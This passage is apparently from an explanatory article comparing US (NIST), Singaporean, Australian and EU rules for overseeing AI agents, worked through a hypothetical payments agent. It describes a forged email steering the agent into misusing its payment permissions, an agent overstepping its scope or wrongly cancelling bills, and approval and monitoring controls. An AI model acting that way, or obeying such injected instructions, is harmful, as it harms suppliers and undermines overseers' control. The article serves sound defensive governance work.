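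Separating permission from decision protects against what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. Suppose a forged email tricks the accounts agent into trying to release £40,000 to a new account. If the agent may hold payments but not release them, separate access software blocks the request and logs the attempt, because the email hasn't changed the agent's permissions. But if the attacker had tricked the agent into holding an honest supplier's payment, the software would have allowed it, because the agent is permitted to hold payments. NIST therefore wants several tenets to work together, and says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

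Many companies keep passwords away from agents by using a proxy, a program that adds the credential after the agent makes its request. A poor implementation can also undo this protection. Thakker warns that a proxy that adds the credential to any request is itself a confused deputy. The proxy needs its own list of permitted destinations. If every agent shares one credential behind it, they all look identical in the logs.

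In August, NIST listed the overuse of human approvals among the poor practices that could bring back old security problems, alongside shared passwords and overly broad access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. Constant requests cause approval fatigue and can blur accountability, because the record then shows that a person approved something she barely read. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes an alternative NIST proposed, in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves the plan.

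NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* gives some reasons why. The Kantara Initiative, an organisation that works on digital identity, tried to extend its risk framework to agents and found it needed a separate one. Anyone can create an agent without going through a standard process for issuing credentials, copy it many times, and delete it seconds later. An agent can also change while its permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls identity drift. If the accounts agent's supplier replaces the underlying model, the bank will still see the name it trusted before, but the manager's evidence about the agent's judgement will have come from the old model.

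### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026, for any organisation that deploys agents. It predates the October practices, which the National Law Review describes as the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. Australia has added best-practice guidance on agents to the technical standard for AI in its own government agencies. Singapore and Australia both expect agents to be useful and ask for controls in proportion to the risk.

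| | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomy | Choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before it starts | Set bounds on the agent's planning and control the routes by which it can act |
| Approval | Define checkpoints where a person must approve, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Build clear decision points and approvals into the workflow |
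| Monitoring | Test before release, introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them | Watch for drift, anomalies and changes in what the agent has authority to do |
| Responsibility | Keep people accountable, divide duties among those involved, and train and inform users | Settle who has decision rights and who is accountable before deployment |

Singapore gives users a larger role by asking organisations to tell them what an agent can do and train them to use it responsibly. This would help the accounts manager, who needs to know whether an agent that reports no duplicates has found none or never looked. A supplier could also use these measures to blame her for trusting its product.

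Australia's guidance gives more attention to an agent's memory and retirement. Agencies should define what an agent retains and for how long, be able to halt it and restore a safe state, and shut down its access when they retire it. The advice to retain less is in tension with the US practices, which favour extensive records for investigators. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile those practices with their privacy and data-retention duties before an incident. For the accounts office, that might mean keeping a complete record of payment actions but a much shorter one of the mailbox, which also contains employees' sick notes.

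The Australian guidance also favours having people "on the loop", meaning the agent runs by itself while someone watches and can intervene. The agent could then place a hold at two in the morning, unless the agency had made holds one of its approval points.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The oversight requirements in the European Union's AI Act will be legally binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used for recruitment, judging a person's creditworthiness, and safety functions in certain products. The Act has no separate category for agents.

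Under Article 14, a company must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

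The Act requires that people be able to supervise the system. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, though two people must generally verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous agent needs stronger measures. The Act does not set a maximum level of autonomy.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that pays suppliers' bills probably falls outside both groups, but the oversight duty would apply to one that screens job applicants.

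### The accounts agent under each rule

Suppose the agent finds the suspected duplicate at 2 a.m., the bank releases payments at 6 a.m., and the manager reads her messages at 9 a.m. The table shows how each rule would affect an attempt by the agent to cancel a genuine bill and a hold on a real duplicate.

| Rule | A wrong cancellation | A useful hold |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal access (US practices and tenets; Singapore) | The bank refuses it if the agent has no permission to cancel | Goes ahead if the manager included holds in the agent's permissions; otherwise impossible |
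| Written scope (US practices) | Less likely, but still possible | Goes ahead if the scope mentions holds |
| Separate identity and unalterable log (tenets) | Still possible, but easy to trace | No delay |
| Human involvement at high stakes (tenets; Singapore) | Waits for the manager | May wait too, depending on how she measures the stakes |
| Decision points in the workflow (Australia) | Waits if cancelling is a decision point | Waits only if holding is one as well |
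| Monitoring and automatic shutdown (US practices; Australia) | May stop later cancellations after the first | Fails if a false alarm or broken monitor has shut the agent down |
| Notifying those affected (US practices) | Comes afterwards, if it applies at all | No delay |
| EU oversight duty | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

Minimal access protects best against a wrong cancellation, because it works even if the agent is confident, mistaken or under an attacker's influence. It is also the easiest rule to apply too strictly. A manager who defines the task as "prepare Friday's payments" might reasonably conclude that the agent doesn't need the power to stop a payment, and the duplicate payment would then go out.

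The effect of an approval rule depends mostly on which actions it covers. Under the values used earlier, stopping a real duplicate gains 10, a wrong hold loses 2, a wrong cancellation loses 90, and a question that nobody answers in time loses 1. If a bill has a 60% chance of being a duplicate, cancelling it has an expected result of −30. A rule that makes an overconfident agent ask before cancelling therefore improves the result by 29, even if nobody answers in time. Holding the bill has an expected result of 5.2, so requiring approval for holds too would reduce the result by 6.2 if nobody answered.

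The rule "Involve a person as the stakes rise" is therefore incomplete until the operator decides how to measure the stakes. It makes more sense to consider how much harm the action would do if it were wrong, and whether the manager could reverse it, than to go by the size of the payment. If payment size decided, the agent could hold a £200 bill by itself but would have to ask about a £40,000 one, even though that is the duplicate the manager would most want it to catch. If harm and reversibility decided, cancelling a £200 order for a part that a factory can't run without may need approval more than holding £40,000 until morning. Thakker makes a similar distinction for agents that change a company's computer systems. He would let them propose a change but not apply it without the usual review.

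The agencies also want operators to have policies for stopping agents when a monitor fails, which is sensible for an agent that might be attacking somebody. But when the accounts agent stops, the payments it has already scheduled still go out, and freezing them all would block wages and payments to honest suppliers. None of these documents can define a safe halt for the manager's office, so she has to do that beforehand. She could, for example, have the bank keep existing holds in place and release everything else.

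### What the rules leave open

Most of these rules are voluntary, but a buyer can put them in a contract. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the US practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, although they are expressly not legal guidance. The lawyer also predicts that the new definitions will shape insurance questionnaires and evidence requests in lawsuits. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

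The rules also rarely state how much autonomy is too much. The US practices let senior leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable, Singapore asks organisations to set limits, and the EU asks for oversight to match the risk. A fair argument for this flexibility is that a level of autonomy that is harmless in a simulation could be reckless at a bank. But a careless leader could accept too much risk. Regulators could limit particular powers without fixing a general level of autonomy, for instance by barring any agent from both adding a new bank account and paying money into it.

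These rules do little for people outside the organisation. Ariel Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) that NIST's guide leaves victims dangerously exposed. His company has an interest in selling them protection, but the guide does leave a gap. Under Practice 8, operators should notify those whose systems an agent compromised, but the practice is voluntary, so it gives nobody a right to that notice or to compensation. The honest supplier whose bill the accounts agent wrongly holds may not even qualify for notice, because nobody broke into his systems and, if the agent had permission to place the hold, there was no control incident. He would have to rely on his contract and the ordinary law on late payment.

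There is also very little evidence that the rules work as a set. Some of the US practices, such as single-use infrastructure and restricted communication between agents, would probably have obstructed the Hugging Face attack. This is weak evidence because the agencies wrote the practices after the attack and almost certainly took its causes into account. In tests of individual measures, an enforced read-only permission worked, but a clearly written scope and human approval were both unreliable.

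An accounts office could not easily fill this gap from its own records. If a rule cut the share of nights when the agent oversteps from 2% to 1%, the manager would need about 2,300 nights with the rule and 2,300 without it, or more than 12 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Large suppliers could pool records from many customers, and researchers could run the same agents in simulated offices with and without each rule. Both would need to count missed duplicates as well as wrong cancellations, or the strictest rule would always appear to be the best.

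### NIST's next steps

NIST is working on several further documents, including a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, released on 9 November, with a new index for attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and pairs them with ways to reduce the harm. A shared vocabulary should make incident reports easier to compare, and NIST intends the draft to inform other standards. Comments close on 18 December 2026.

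The first paper from NIST's project on agent identity drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. NIST plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The examples should show which tenets a company can meet with software it can already buy.

NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to security incidents. Participants at its May workshop, which drew more than 400 people, warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Related work would update NIST's guidance on logs and bring organisations together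 to share lessons from incidents.

The main guidance has changed slowly. A timeline in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) shows editions in 2004, 2012 and 2025. Part B could matter most to an accounts office, because it would cover an agent that stops the wrong payment even though no attacker has tampered with it and it has stayed within its permissions.
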